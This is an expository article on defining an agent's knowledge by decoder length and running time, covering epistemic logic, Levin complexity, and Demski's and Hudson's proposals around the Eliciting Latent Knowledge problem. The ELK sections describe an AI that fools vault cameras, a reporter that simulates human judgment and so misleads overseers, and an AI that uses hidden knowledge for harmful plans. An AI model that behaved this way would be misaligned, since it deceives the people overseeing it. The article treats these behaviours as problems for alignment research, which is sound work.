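# Formal definitions of an agent's knowledge by program length and running time

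## The question and the tools needed to state it

A formal definition of knowledge is meant to state exactly when an agent knows a fact. The agent may be a person, a process in a computer network or a trained neural network. Logicians have usually asked what information the agent's internal state carries. A more recent approach also considers how hard that information is to extract. Under this approach, the agent knows a fact if a short, fast program could read the fact off its state. The subject draws on epistemic logic (the logic of statements about knowing), the theory of computation and, since 2021, research into what AI systems know but do not report.

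A plain-text machine stores a book as ordinary characters. A cipher machine stores the same book encrypted. A billion-year machine has no copy in any form, only data from which a known procedure would compute the book word for word after running for a billion years. Which of these machines knows how the last chapter ends?

"Yes" seems right for the plain-text machine and "no" for the billion-year machine. For the cipher machine, one might first ask where the key is. These are only intuitions, but a definition should either reproduce them or come with a reason for overruling them. It should also rest on properties of the machines that someone could in principle measure.

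### Truth in every possible world

Epistemic logicians typically define knowledge through possible worlds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* entry notes. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of a textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, gives the example of an agent walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of the weather in London. The example needs only two worlds, one in which both cities are sunny and one in which San Francisco is sunny and London is rainy. The agent sees and remembers the same things in both, so it cannot tell which is actual. It knows that San Francisco is sunny, because that is true in both worlds. It does not know that London is sunny, even if it is, because it cannot rule out the world in which London is rainy. If a reliable Londoner phoned to report the weather, the agent would have different memories in the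 two worlds and would then know whether London is sunny.

An agent's state is its full internal record in a given world. For a trained model, this is the execution trace, which contains every intermediate value the model computes. *Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, counts two worlds as indistinguishable to an agent exactly when its state is the same in both. If $s(w)$ is the agent's state in world $w$, then the agent has possible-worlds knowledge of a fact $\varphi$ in $w$ if and only if $\varphi$ is true in every world $w'$ with $s(w') = s(w)$.

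The definition does not require the agent to compute anything, or even to be able to answer a question. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the designer of a system ascribes the knowledge from outside, which is often all a designer wants when analysing networks of communicating computers. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, defended a similar view for robots, analysing knowledge as a relation between a machine's state and the state of its surroundings. In this sense, a thermostat whose metal strip bends only above twenty degrees knows that the room is warm when the strip is bent. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, pointed out that this sort of knowledge can obey the usual logical laws even if the machine stores no formulas.

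The trouble starts with the book. Suppose that all three machines came by their contents honestly, so that in every world under consideration the stored text, the ciphertext or the data really do match the book. Suppose too that the cipher machine has the key in memory. In every world where the plain-text machine has its present state, the last chapter ends the same way. The same holds for the cipher machine, since ciphertext and key together fix the text. It also holds for the billion-year machine, since the data fix the output of the procedure whether or not anybody ever runs it. All three machines therefore have possible-worlds knowledge of the ending, and in exactly the same degree. (The same indifference to computation credits an agent with every logical truth, a difficulty called logical omniscience.)

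Even without the key, the cipher machine almost certainly has possible-worlds knowledge of the ending, provided its possible worlds contain only books in readable English. English is so redundant that decrypting a long ciphertext with a wrong key nearly always produces gibberish, so a long enough ciphertext fits only one readable message. Cryptographers call the length at which this happens the unicity distance and estimate it as $U = H(K)/D$, where $H(K)$ is the uncertainty of the key in bits and $D$ is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. Lecture slides from the University of Virginia (2001) give $D$ as 3.4 for English and $U$ as about 25 letters for a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. By the same formula, the unicity distance for a 128-bit key is about 38 letters, and a book has hundreds of thousands. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* defines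 the unicity distance by what an opponent could work out "given enough computing time", and the definition of possible-worlds knowledge also sets no limit on computing time.

The one exception is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Its unicity distance is infinite. Every message of the right length fits the ciphertext, so a machine without the pad does not know the ending under any definition. The possible-worlds definition of knowledge works well for this kind of ignorance, where the information is absent.

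Halpern and colleagues remark that a cryptographic key can count as part of an agent's data or as part of its decryption procedure, and that the right choice depends on the application. Redrawing the boundary of the state in this way does not exclude the billion-year machine. The older view that Rosenschein was arguing against does not exclude it either. On that view, a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from sentences it does store. Decrypting a text and running a computation for a billion years are both derivations, so without a limit on how long a derivation may take, this view also counts all three machines as knowing the fact.

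### Program length

The machines differ in how difficult it is to get from the state to the answer. A decoder is any program that takes the agent's state as input and answers a question about the world. Decoding can be difficult because the decoder needs many instructions or because it takes a long time to run.

Algorithmic information theory has a standard way of measuring the instructions. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, contrasts two strings of 64 digits. One is "01" repeated 32 times, and that phrase is already a complete description of it. The other looks like the record of a series of coin tosses, and presumably has no description much shorter than itself. To make "description" exact, fix one general-purpose computer $U$, the reference machine, and measure program length as the number of bits in a program written for it. The complexity of a string $x$ is then the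 length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Very few strings have a description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than longer strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, by a counting theorem that Fortnow's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity* lists among the basic results.

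A variant of this measure, $K(x|y)$, applies it to knowledge by giving the program a second string $y$, the agent's state, as input that doesn't count toward the program's length. Printing a novel without any input would normally take a program of hundreds of thousands of bits, because the program would have to contain the novel in compressed form. With the plain-text machine's memory as input, a program of a few dozen bits that copies out the text might be enough. A program so much shorter than the novel must be getting the novel from the state.

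The choice of reference machine seems arbitrary, but its effect on program length is limited. Suppose $p$ is the shortest program for $x$ on another machine $V$. An interpreter for $V$ that runs on $U$, followed by $p$, will print $x$ on $U$. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits, then $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$, and $c$ is the same for every string. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved a version of this invariance theorem in the 1960s, and Hutter reports that many regard it as the birth of the field.

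An additive constant can matter a good deal in a definition of knowledge, though it hardly matters for strings of a million bits. Decoders may be short, and whether an agent counts as knowing something may depend on whether a number is above a limit. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, a decoder that needs 300 bits on one machine might need 2,300 on the other. Any limit therefore has to specify a reference machine, and a small difference between two agents may not hold on another machine.

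### Adding the running time

Program length alone still fails on the billion-year machine, because its decoder can be very short. The decoder only has to run the known procedure on the data, however long that takes. Fortnow raises the same objection to the plain definition on behalf of complexity theorists, arguing that a small program for $x$ is useless if it takes the life of the universe to produce $x$.

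Leonid Levin's remedy was to add the logarithm of the running time to the length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log t : U(p) = x \text{ in } t \text{ steps}\}.$$

The Levin complexity of a job is the smallest sum of program length and log running time among all programs that do it. With logarithms to base 2, one extra bit of program adds as much to this sum as doubling the running time.

Suppose we want to add up the whole numbers from 1 to $2^{20}$, a little over a million. A short, slow program adds the numbers one at a time. If it is 60 bits long and takes four steps per number, it runs for $2^{22}$ steps, and its total is $60 + 22 = 82$. A longer, faster program uses the formula $n(n+1)/2$. If it is 70 bits long and takes 32 steps, or $2^5$, its total is $70 + 5 = 75$. The longer program has the lower total, so the Levin complexity of the task is at most 75; it could be less, because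 some other program might have a lower total still. If the sum stops at $2^{10}$ instead and the program lengths don't change, the slow program needs only $2^{12}$ steps. Its total drops to 72, which is lower than the faster program's.

Levin complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, while some other measures, including one due to Eric Allender that Fortnow lists, add the whole running time. The logarithm can be justified by considering a blind search. Suppose someone wants the output but has no idea which program produces it, so they run all programs side by side, giving each program of length $\ell$ a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the total time. A program that needs $t$ steps will finish once the whole search has used $t \cdot 2^{\ell}$ steps. The logarithm of that number is $\ell + \log t$, so Levin complexity is roughly the logarithm of the time the search would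 take to produce the answer. This assumes that the searcher can recognise the right answer, which is a serious assumption when the question is what some other agent knows.

Levin complexity also has the practical advantage of being computable. No procedure can compute $K(x)$ in general, because a short program that is still running might yet stop and print $x$. For Levin complexity, once a search finds a program that prints $x$ and whose length plus $\log_2$ of its running time is 75, it can abandon any other program that has run for more than $2^{75}$ steps.

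The measure ranks the machines in the expected order, but the gap between them is smaller than the story suggests. At a billion steps a second, a billion years is about $3 \times 10^{25}$ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 85. Reading half a million characters at one step each gives a logarithm of about 19. If the two decoders are equally long, the billion-year machine scores only 66 bits worse than the plain-text machine, which is about the length of eight characters of program text. A limit set between the two scores would classify the machines correctly, but a change of reference machine could easily shift either score by more than 66 bits. The cipher machine's position depends on the key and on how much decryption adds to its score, which in turn depends on how the measure penalizes running time.

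### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Work on AI safety gave these measures a new use. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI does. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will record next, given its recent images and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video will get a good rating.

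Some of those actions will be too complicated for a person to follow. One sequence might keep the thief out, while another might let someone swap the diamond for a fake, or might put a picture of a diamond in front of the lens. The predicted video and the rating are the same in each case. Whether the real diamond is still there is a latent variable, meaning a fact about the world that the predictor's state may determine even if its output doesn't show it. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works when the AI's plans are good enough to fake the view from every camera.

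They hope to ask the predictor. It predicted what a tampered camera would show, so they reason that it must in some sense have known about the tampering. This intuition is strong, but possible-worlds knowledge captures it poorly. The predictor's state includes the starting images and the full list of actions. If those and the laws of physics determine where the diamond ends up, then the predictor "knows" where the diamond will be before computing anything, just as the billion-year machine "knows" the book. People want to find out whether the predictor also holds the diamond's location in a form that somebody could use.

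To find the answer, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are confident of what happened, and hope its answers stay honest on hard ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training.

One reporter is the direct translator. Suppose the predictor represents the world as a huge list of positions in space and what is at each, while a human observer thinks in terms such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond in the list and checks which of the human's terms covers its coordinates. Its answer is right even when the video is misleading. The other reporter is the human simulator, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and answers with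 what a person would conclude from seeing them. The two reporters agree on every training example that people labelled correctly, so training on those examples does not favour the translator. If people mislabelled a few examples, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. When a plan removes the diamond but leaves the video looking normal, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

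A preference for short, fast programs does not by itself select the direct translator, which reports honestly, over the human simulator, which does not. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a toy world built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object and compare it with the grid cell by cell, so its length and running time both grow in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator needs only the rules by which the objects seem to behave, and on the report's assumptions its length and running time grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the direct translator can therefore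 be both longer and slower than the human simulator. Program length and running time may still help define what the predictor knows.

The report asks that a trained model never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another, but an appendix on the word begins, "We don't pretend to have a formal definition". The appendix instead lists informal signs of knowledge, among them that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and that this tracking helps the model perform well. Christiano and colleagues thought this was enough for now, because the proposals they had examined failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. That is a fair defence of a research method that looks for counterexamples, but informal signs are less useful for proving that a method works, or that none can, because a proof must also cover the doubtful cases.

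Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, discussed the gap in *ELK Thought Dump*, a set of notes on the report. Demski describes the reporter's job as translating the predictor's private view of the world into terms that people share. He grants that defining knowledge is notoriously hard, but suspects that a solution may have to rely on a definition. In March 2022 he proposed a candidate definition called L-knowledge, which is based on decoders whose length plus log running time is below a limit $L$.

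## Knowledge as a short, fast and correct program

Demski's definition covers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. A decoder for that question takes the predictor's execution trace in some situation and outputs two bits. The first bit is true if the decoder can answer the question from this trace, and false if it abstains. When the first bit is true, the second bit is the answer. Demski writes $K$ for the decoder's length (the length of this particular program, not the shortest one possible) and $T$ for its running time. The predictor has L-knowledge of the answer in a situation when some such decoder has $K + \log T < L$ and outputs true as its first bit in that situation.

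That wording leaves the most important condition implicit: the decoder must be right whenever it answers. To write the condition out, let $W$ be the set of situations under consideration, $s(w)$ the agent's state in situation $w$, and $X(w)$ the true answer there. A decoder $p$ turns a state $s$ into a pair of bits, $a_p(s)$ and $b_p(s)$. It is correct for $X$ if

$$\text{for every } w' \in W:\quad a_p(s(w')) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; b_p(s(w')) = X(w').$$

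The agent has L-knowledge of $X$ in $w$ if and only if some decoder $p$ is correct for $X$ and also satisfies

$$a_p(s(w)) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \ell(p) + \log T_p(s(w)) < L.$$

The decoder must be correct throughout $W$, but it only has to answer, and to do so quickly, in $w$. Demski does not specify which situations belong in $W$. He also does not specify whether $T$ is the running time in $w$, as written here, or the longest time the decoder ever takes. If a question has more than two possible answers, the second output can be longer.

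An agent can have L-knowledge only of what is true, because the actual situation is itself in $W$. An agent that has L-knowledge at one limit has it at every higher limit. L-knowledge at any limit also implies possible-worlds knowledge. Suppose a correct decoder answers "yes" in $w$. In any other situation with the same state, the decoder receives the same input, so it answers "yes" there too, and because it is correct, "yes" must be true there. The two definitions can therefore differ only when an agent has possible-worlds knowledge but lacks L-knowledge.

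It is much easier to show that an agent has L-knowledge than to show that it doesn't. Suppose the question for the machines that store a book is whether the last word is "home", and that the plain-text machine and the billion-year machine each have a 100-bit decoder. With the running times estimated earlier, their totals are about 119 and 185. If $L$ is 150, the plain-text machine knows the answer, and its decoder is enough to prove it. The billion-year machine lacks the knowledge only if no correct decoder has a total below 150. Proving that requires an argument about every program of up to 150 bits, including shortcuts nobody has thought of.

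### Why the decoder must be right elsewhere and may abstain

Suppose the vault's predictor stores the diamond's position in a fixed place in its state, and that this entry is empty whenever the power fails. The table compares how three decoders answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" in four situations.

| Situation | Recorded position | True answer | Always answers "yes" | Reads the entry, never abstains | Reads the entry, abstains if it is empty |
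|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | in the vault | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Theft | in a bag | no | yes (wrong) | no | no |
| Power cut, no thief | empty | yes | yes | no (wrong) | abstains |
| Power cut and theft | empty | no | yes (wrong) | no | abstains |

If the decoder only had to be right in the actual situation, the constant program "yes" would show that the predictor knows the diamond is safe on a quiet night. After a theft, the constant program "no" would do the same for the opposite answer. Demski points out that one of these two programs is right whatever the truth is, and both are extremely short and fast. Every agent would then know the answer to every yes-or-no question at a very low $L$. So would a brick, since neither program even reads the state. Requiring correctness in all four situations removes both constant programs, because each of them is wrong in two. (It does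 not remove them for a question whose answer never varies, such as whether 83 is prime.)

Decoders need the option to abstain because the predictor's state is the same in both power cuts. Any decoder must therefore give the same output in both, and any answer would be wrong in one. If decoders always had to answer, none would be correct, and the predictor would not know where the diamond is even on a quiet night when the position is plainly recorded. A fact would count as known only if the agent's state revealed it in every situation. The first bit lets a decoder abstain during a power cut, so the predictor can still know the diamond's position at other times.

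Abstaining makes the decoder longer, because the decoder has to contain the test for when to abstain. A short test can detect an empty entry. But if the predictor keeps the last recorded position during a power cut without marking it as out of date, the decoder must look for signs of the power cut elsewhere in the state. Those instructions add to its length on quiet nights as well. How easily the predictor counts as knowing on a quiet night thus depends partly on how hard it is to tell quiet nights from power cuts. This seems reasonable, since people are similarly reluctant to say that someone knows the time from a working clock if that person could not tell it from a stopped one.

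Demski thinks the definition might be too permissive, because a decoder could recognise a single situation and answer only there. He also thinks it may be too strict, because it gives no credit to a decoder that is right 95% of the time.

### Demski's three levels

The definition arose from a worry about how much computation a correct translation needs. In one of the worst cases that Christiano and colleagues consider, the direct translator needs an arbitrarily large amount. Any actual training method searches only among reporters of limited size and running time, so it could not find such a translator. Demski hoped to show that a correct translation cannot require so much computation. He observes that a practical method with a good argument for its correctness would usually include such a proof already, since a search typically has to run the translations it considers. Without such a method,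 one has to ask directly how much a correct translation must report, which depends on what the predictor knows. Demski considers three standards, numbered from 1 to 3 in order of increasing computational difficulty.

At level 3, the predictor knows whatever one could infer from its state. Demski had sketched this standard a month earlier in *ELK Thought Dump*, using what he calls a third-person perspective, a probability distribution over both the events people can describe and the predictor's entire computation. To translate a state, one conditions the distribution on it and reads off the probability of each describable event, $P(X \mid s(w))$. Rubi Hudson, who wrote two commentaries on Demski's ideas in July 2022, gives an example. Three events, A, B and C, each happen or not, and all eight combinations are equally likely. An agent can observe only A and B. If it sees that A has happened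 and B has not, two combinations remain, and C happens in one of them. Its state therefore translates to A being certain, B being ruled out and C having a probability of 50%.

This standard is based on the idea that knowledge tracks the truth. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that someone knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Demski keeps the idea but reads "would" as a conditional probability rather than a claim about what would happen if someone intervened. He argues for this with a row of dominoes. A predictor that saw the first domino pushed, and knows that nothing will interfere, knows that the last one will fall. If someone reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so on the interventionist reading it never knew. The conditional reading counts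 the predictor as knowing, because its state and the fall of the last domino almost always occur together.

The domino example also shows that level 3 counts too much as knowledge. If the predictor's state records how somebody set up the row, that record determines how the dominoes will fall, and the reporter has to work out the fall even if the predictor never did. By the same standard, the billion-year machine knows the whole book. Demski does not regard this excess as dangerous, because the danger is that the predictor knows something people do not, and a reporter that tells them even more is no threat. He objects to the computation required, since the reporter might have to simulate a vast number of possible worlds in detail. The distribution would also have to cover worlds whose basic ingredients differ from those people think in, and say what people's words mean there, which is already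 much of the translation problem. Some later formal work uses this kind of idealisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model and assumes that every agent makes optimal use of its model, leaving aside differences in computing power.

L-knowledge is Demski's attempt at level 2. An agent L-knows something if a computationally close version of the agent can report it. Demski imagines owning a book that explains SuperSort, a fictional sorting algorithm faster than any real one. If asked to speed up some code that sorts a list, the owner would look up the algorithm and try it, so in a practical sense the owner knows how to write it. Someone with only an encrypted copy would try a different approach. The two copies may contain the same information, but only the readable one affects what its owner can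 feasibly do.

The formula measures how "close" an agent is to a version of itself that reports the fact. Attaching the decoder to the agent produces that version, and the decoder's total is the distance between the two. Demski uses this to interpret the complaint that an AI system *could have* taken something into account. Suppose a burglar fools the vault's sensors and the AI does nothing because the theft does not affect its reward. If the AI has L-knowledge of the theft, a nearby version of it would have acted on the information, and the complaint is fair. If it has none, any such version would take too much computation to run or be too hard to find. Demski is more worried about an AI that uses hidden knowledge to carry out a harmful plan, and he only conjectures that such knowledge would always be L-knowledge at a fairly low limit.

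A decoder can be fast to run and still be hard to find. For example, a decoder that is 80 bits long and needs $2^{20}$ steps, for a total of 100, finishes in about a thousandth of a second at a billion steps a second. The blind search described earlier would need about $2^{100}$ steps to find it, which would take about 40 trillion years at the same speed. Demski acknowledges that although L-knowledge guarantees that somebody who has the right translation can run it, finding the translation may still be intractable.

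Level 1 is meant to help with the search. It requires the predictor to know that it has accessible knowledge. Demski imagines a person who sincerely believes that water consists of tiny demons, but whose every prediction about water agrees with ordinary chemistry. A close version of this person could give a chemist's answers, so the person knows the chemistry at level 2, but not at level 1, because they don't know that they could answer that way. Demski thinks that to deceive someone, an agent must know that it could have told the truth. If so, a method that drew out only what the predictor knows that it knows might be enough to prevent deception. Such a method might also be easier to find, because the predictor would already partly understand its own translation. But he did not know how to put level 1 into a formula, and the other two levels do not suggest one, because a decoder that reads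 a fact off the agent's state does not show whether the agent could find that decoder.

Level 2 is therefore a compromise between a standard that is impractical to apply and one that nobody has defined. Level 3 seemed to err only by including too much, so a reporter that met it would leave nothing out. Level 2 loses that guarantee, because L-knowledge can omit facts that the predictor really knows. If everything the predictor really knows is also L-knowledge at some practical limit, a reporter that tells people all of the L-knowledge will be at least as informative as the direct translator. Demski says that this condition is not obviously true, and he offers no proof of it.

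### Hudson's L-score

Hudson used the definition to grade questions by how much work their answers require. Some answers need only recall, such as that 2 × 4 is 8 or that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. Others take some thought, such as that 26 × 37 is 962 or that eight US states have names beginning with M. Still others require a procedure that a person can describe but will never finish, such as breaking a strong cipher by trying every key. Hudson sees no sharp line between the last two kinds, since a multiplication can be arbitrarily long. A fast machine may also easily complete a procedure that a person could never finish. A graded measure fits these cases better than a division into known and unknown.

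The measure is L-knowledge with one simplification. Hudson drops the first output bit and considers only questions that have an answer, so a program must answer correctly in all states and may never abstain. The L-score of a question is then the lowest $L$ at which the agent has L-knowledge of the answer:

$$\text{L-score}(X) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 T_p : p \text{ answers } X \text{ correctly in every state}\}.$$

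In other words, it is the Levin complexity of the job of answering the question from the agent's state.

Hudson's example is the question "Is there a screen in front of the camera?" If a program of six units answers it in eight units of time, the total is

$$6 + \log_2 8 = 6 + 3 = 9.$$

Hudson calls this 9-knowledge, treating the limit as "at most $L$" although the definition uses "less than $L$", but the difference does not matter. The same program establishes 10-knowledge and 31-knowledge. It does not rule out 8-knowledge, since a better program might exist, so it shows only that the L-score is at most 9.

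Dropping the first bit means that a program can no longer abstain. In the vault with power cuts, no program can answer correctly in both of the situations where the recorded position is empty. The question whether the diamond is in the vault therefore has no L-score, although on most nights the predictor's state contains the answer. Hudson suggests in a footnote that "the question has no answer" could count as an answer. That works for a question with a false presupposition, such as what colour the thief's hat is when there is no thief. It does not help with the power cut, because the diamond is either there or not and the predictor does not know which. Demski's version describes what an agent knows in a situation, while Hudson's describes how accessible the answer to a question is across all situations. Hudson's is also more demanding. A program that always answers correctly becomes a correct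 decoder in Demski's sense once a few extra instructions set the first bit to true, but a decoder that sometimes abstains does not pass Hudson's test.

Hudson thinks the exact formula matters little, as long as the score rises when either length or time does. This is right for Hudson's main purpose, which is to show that a question's difficulty has an upper bound, because any sensible formula of this kind gives a finite score for a finite length and time. The choice matters more when someone uses a limit on the score to decide which agents know a fact, because two such formulas can rank the same pair of decoders in opposite orders.

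A more serious complication is that the difficulty of a question depends on what one already knows. Adding up all the prime numbers below 100,000 takes a long time, but it is much quicker for someone who has the sum of those below 99,000, and trivial for someone who has the sum of those below 99,999. Hudson therefore defines base-knowledge as the answers that take no calculation and only have to be retrieved. For a person, this includes the capital of Canada and whatever is in view. For a reporter, it is everything that it can answer directly from within the predictor. Using base-knowledge adds nothing to a question's L-score, which measures only the work that remains once the base-knowledge is available.

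Ignoring the resources that retrieval requires, as Hudson explicitly does, simplifies the arithmetic but may hide much of the total. A large model's trace might contain $2^{40}$ values, about a trillion, and specifying the location of one takes only about 40 bits. But an answer may also be spread over many values in a code unrelated to human words, as the objects in the Game of Life example were. A definition of latent knowledge should decide whether "there is an object here" belongs to the predictor's base-knowledge or results from a long calculation on it.

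### Bounding a score by splitting the question

Given some base-knowledge, one can find an upper bound on the L-score of a question without knowing the best way to answer it. The method is to split the question into sub-questions whose answers would settle it, write a program that combines those answers, and then do the same for each sub-question until only base-knowledge is left. Hudson pictures the result as a net in which every question is a node and the questions it directly depends on are its parents. The parent-L-score of a question is what its L-score would be if the answers to its parents were already given. The sum of the parent-L-scores of the question and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, is an upper bound on its L-score.

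Suppose the predictor's base-knowledge includes the positions of the diamond and every person, and the boundaries of the vault. The question is whether somebody has taken the diamond, meaning it is outside the vault and within a person's reach. Each row of this example gives one program with its length and running time.

| Question | Answers the program uses | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂ steps |
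|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond inside the vault? | Positions and boundaries | 40 | 64 | 46 |
| Is the diamond within a person's reach? | Positions | 50 | 256 | 58 |
| Has somebody taken the diamond? | The two answers above | 10 | 4 | 12 |

The last column adds up to 116, so the L-score of the final question is at most 116. Keeping length and time apart until the end gives a better figure. The three programs have a combined length of 100 bits and take 324 steps one after another, and

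$$100 + \log_2 324 \approx 108.3.$$

The improvement comes from taking the logarithm of the total time once, where the first method adds three separate logarithms.

Even the bound of 108.3 may be far too high. If the first two programs contain the same 20-bit routine for comparing coordinates, they can share one copy, which lowers the bound to about 88. When the diamond is inside the vault, nobody has taken it, so the second program need not run. Someone might also find a single program that answers the question without sub-questions. Hudson accepts this looseness because the argument needs only some finite bound. The people who split the question need not be clever about it either, since a poor choice of sub-questions raises the bound but does not invalidate it.

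Hudson then extends the bound from people to reporters. A reporter has to be able to answer anything people ask, so every question in a person's net also appears in the reporter's. If the reporter starts with at least as much base-knowledge as the person, it needs no more work than the person does. Hudson concedes that this assumption is strict, and adds that it is enough if the reporter can answer with little work whatever a person can answer at once. Even the weaker assumption is substantial. A person can find out whether the diamond is still there by walking into the vault and looking. The predictor's state contains only its own internal record, so the bound carries over only if something in that record can replace looking and takes little work to use. It is uncertain whether such a substitute exists in predictors that describe the world very differently from people.

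Paul Christiano had meanwhile given Demski a different reason to expect a bound on the direct translator's complexity relative to the predictor. He argued that if knowledge is what the predictor uses to predict well, a reporter should need little more than the part of the predictor that uses it, plus a fixed amount for the human way of describing things. Hudson replies that this argument covers only what the predictor represents explicitly. The predictor may represent the diamond's position and the vault's boundaries without ever comparing them, and people would still want to say that it knows whether the diamond is inside. The reporter then has to make the comparison, and other questions require longer calculations, with no upper limit on their length.

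Christiano could answer that after a long enough calculation, the reporter is discovering something new rather than reporting what the predictor knew. One could use the L-score to draw this line by requiring honest answers only to questions that score below some limit. The result of comparing two positions would then count as part of what the predictor knows, but the result of a billion-year calculation would not. Choosing the limit would still require judgment.

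None of this limits the size of a reporter that must answer every question. Each question may have a finite L-score while the scores have no upper limit, so some question will be too hard for a reporter of any given size. Hudson adds that limiting the difficulty of each question would not be enough either, without a limit on the number of questions. A limit on the score leaves only finitely many different questions, but a limit of 100 could still allow nearly $2^{100}$, far too many to build a separate program for each.

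If people will only ever ask a finite list of questions, say ten, each with a bound like the 108.3 above, a reporter that answers them all needs little more than a thousand bits of program, not counting what it takes to retrieve base-knowledge. Hudson thinks this could be enough for the vault, where the main question is whether the diamond is inside and a few more would clear up the borderline cases. A training method could then choose from a finite set of candidate reporters. The human simulator may well be among them, since "What would a person who saw this video say about the diamond?" is also a question with an L-score in Hudson's net.

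## Knowledge in epistemic logic and its versions for bounded reasoners

Possible-worlds knowledge does not distinguish the plain-text machine from the billion-year machine. This is a defect for anyone who wants to learn what a machine can report, but a strength for designers of distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. Halpern and colleagues describe such a system by its possible runs, each of which gives the state of every process at every moment. A designer can often work out the runs fairly easily from the protocol, the rules that the processes follow. The runs then determine what each process knows at each moment, however well it can reason.

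Suppose one process keeps sending a message to another over an unreliable line and should stop only once the message has arrived. The sender's program can react only to the sender's own state, so if it stops in one situation, it also stops in every other situation where that state is the same. A program that never stops too early therefore stops only if the message has arrived in all of those situations, which means the sender has possible-worlds knowledge of its arrival. This holds for programs of any length or speed. If a designer shows that the sender lacks this knowledge before the third round, then no program given the same messages could safely stop before that round. A definition that limits computation could not support such a general conclusion, because a program that exceeds the limit might still succeed.

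Possible-worlds knowledge predicts the sender's behavior less well. A third process may send the sender something that could not exist unless the original message had arrived. The sender then has enough information to stop sending, but it will probably keep sending until it receives an acknowledgement, because few designers would program a search for such indirect evidence. Halpern and colleagues suggest that designers who write "once the sender knows" often have a particular test in mind, such as whether an acknowledgement has arrived.

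### Logical omniscience

Under the possible-worlds definition, an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. A logical truth is true in every world, so it is true in all the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, and the agent knows it. If the agent knows $\varphi$ and knows that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, then both are true in all of those worlds, so $\psi$ is too, and the agent knows $\psi$. Repeating this argument extends the result to proofs of any length.

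Arithmetic is also the same in every possible world, so an agent that knows a certain number is 3,127 knows that its prime factors are 53 and 59. The same would be true if the number had six hundred digits.

Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, accept that logical omniscience is harmless in many applications, but not in security. An analyst may want to show that a message stays secret from an adversary who cannot factor large numbers. In one common kind of encryption, anybody may learn the product of two large primes, but only the intended reader has the primes. The product determines the primes, so under the possible-worlds definition an adversary who knows the product also knows the primes and the message, and the cipher provides no secrecy. Similar problems arise in game theory, where the players may be unable to compute an equilibrium, and in distributed computing,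 where the best action may depend on facts that no fast program can work out.

Artemov and Kuznets point out in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* that a logically omniscient agent who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White has a strategy that never loses. Such an agent could not lose at tic-tac-toe, although adults who understand the rules sometimes do.

Limiting agents to the easy consequences of what they know does not avoid logical omniscience, because every long proof is a chain of easy steps. If an agent knows the axioms and whatever follows in one step from what it knows, then it knows every line of a thousand-line proof, including the theorem. To deny that it knows the theorem, one has to find a line where the agent knows the premises but misses a trivial conclusion, which makes it look irrational. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience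 as infeasibility*, conclude that a simple division into known and unknown will not solve the problem for a rational agent, and that a solution has to measure how much work each conclusion takes.

### A knowledge algorithm inside the agent

Halpern and colleagues kept possible-worlds knowledge for the designer's purposes and added a second notion for agents that must act on what they know. They divide an agent's state into some data $d$ and a knowledge algorithm $A$, a procedure that takes a statement together with the data and answers "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of $\varphi$ if and only if

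$$A(\varphi, d) = \text{"yes"}.$$

The answer "no" means that the agent does not know $\varphi$, not that $\varphi$ is false.

The state has to include the agent's algorithm because a correct algorithm exists for any given statement, whether or not the agent knows if the statement is true. Either the program that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is right, and an agent could run both without knowing which to trust. Demski excluded these programs by requiring correctness in other situations, while Halpern and colleagues make knowledge depend on which algorithm the agent has.

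Splitting the state also separates knowing how from knowing that. A novice at blackjack sees the cards in hand and on the table and applies a crude rule. An expert who counts cards also remembers the cards from earlier rounds, and so has more data as well as a better algorithm. The odds are against the novice but favour a sufficiently good card counter. If both players saw and remembered the same cards, they could still differ in what they know, which would be impossible if knowledge depended only on the data.

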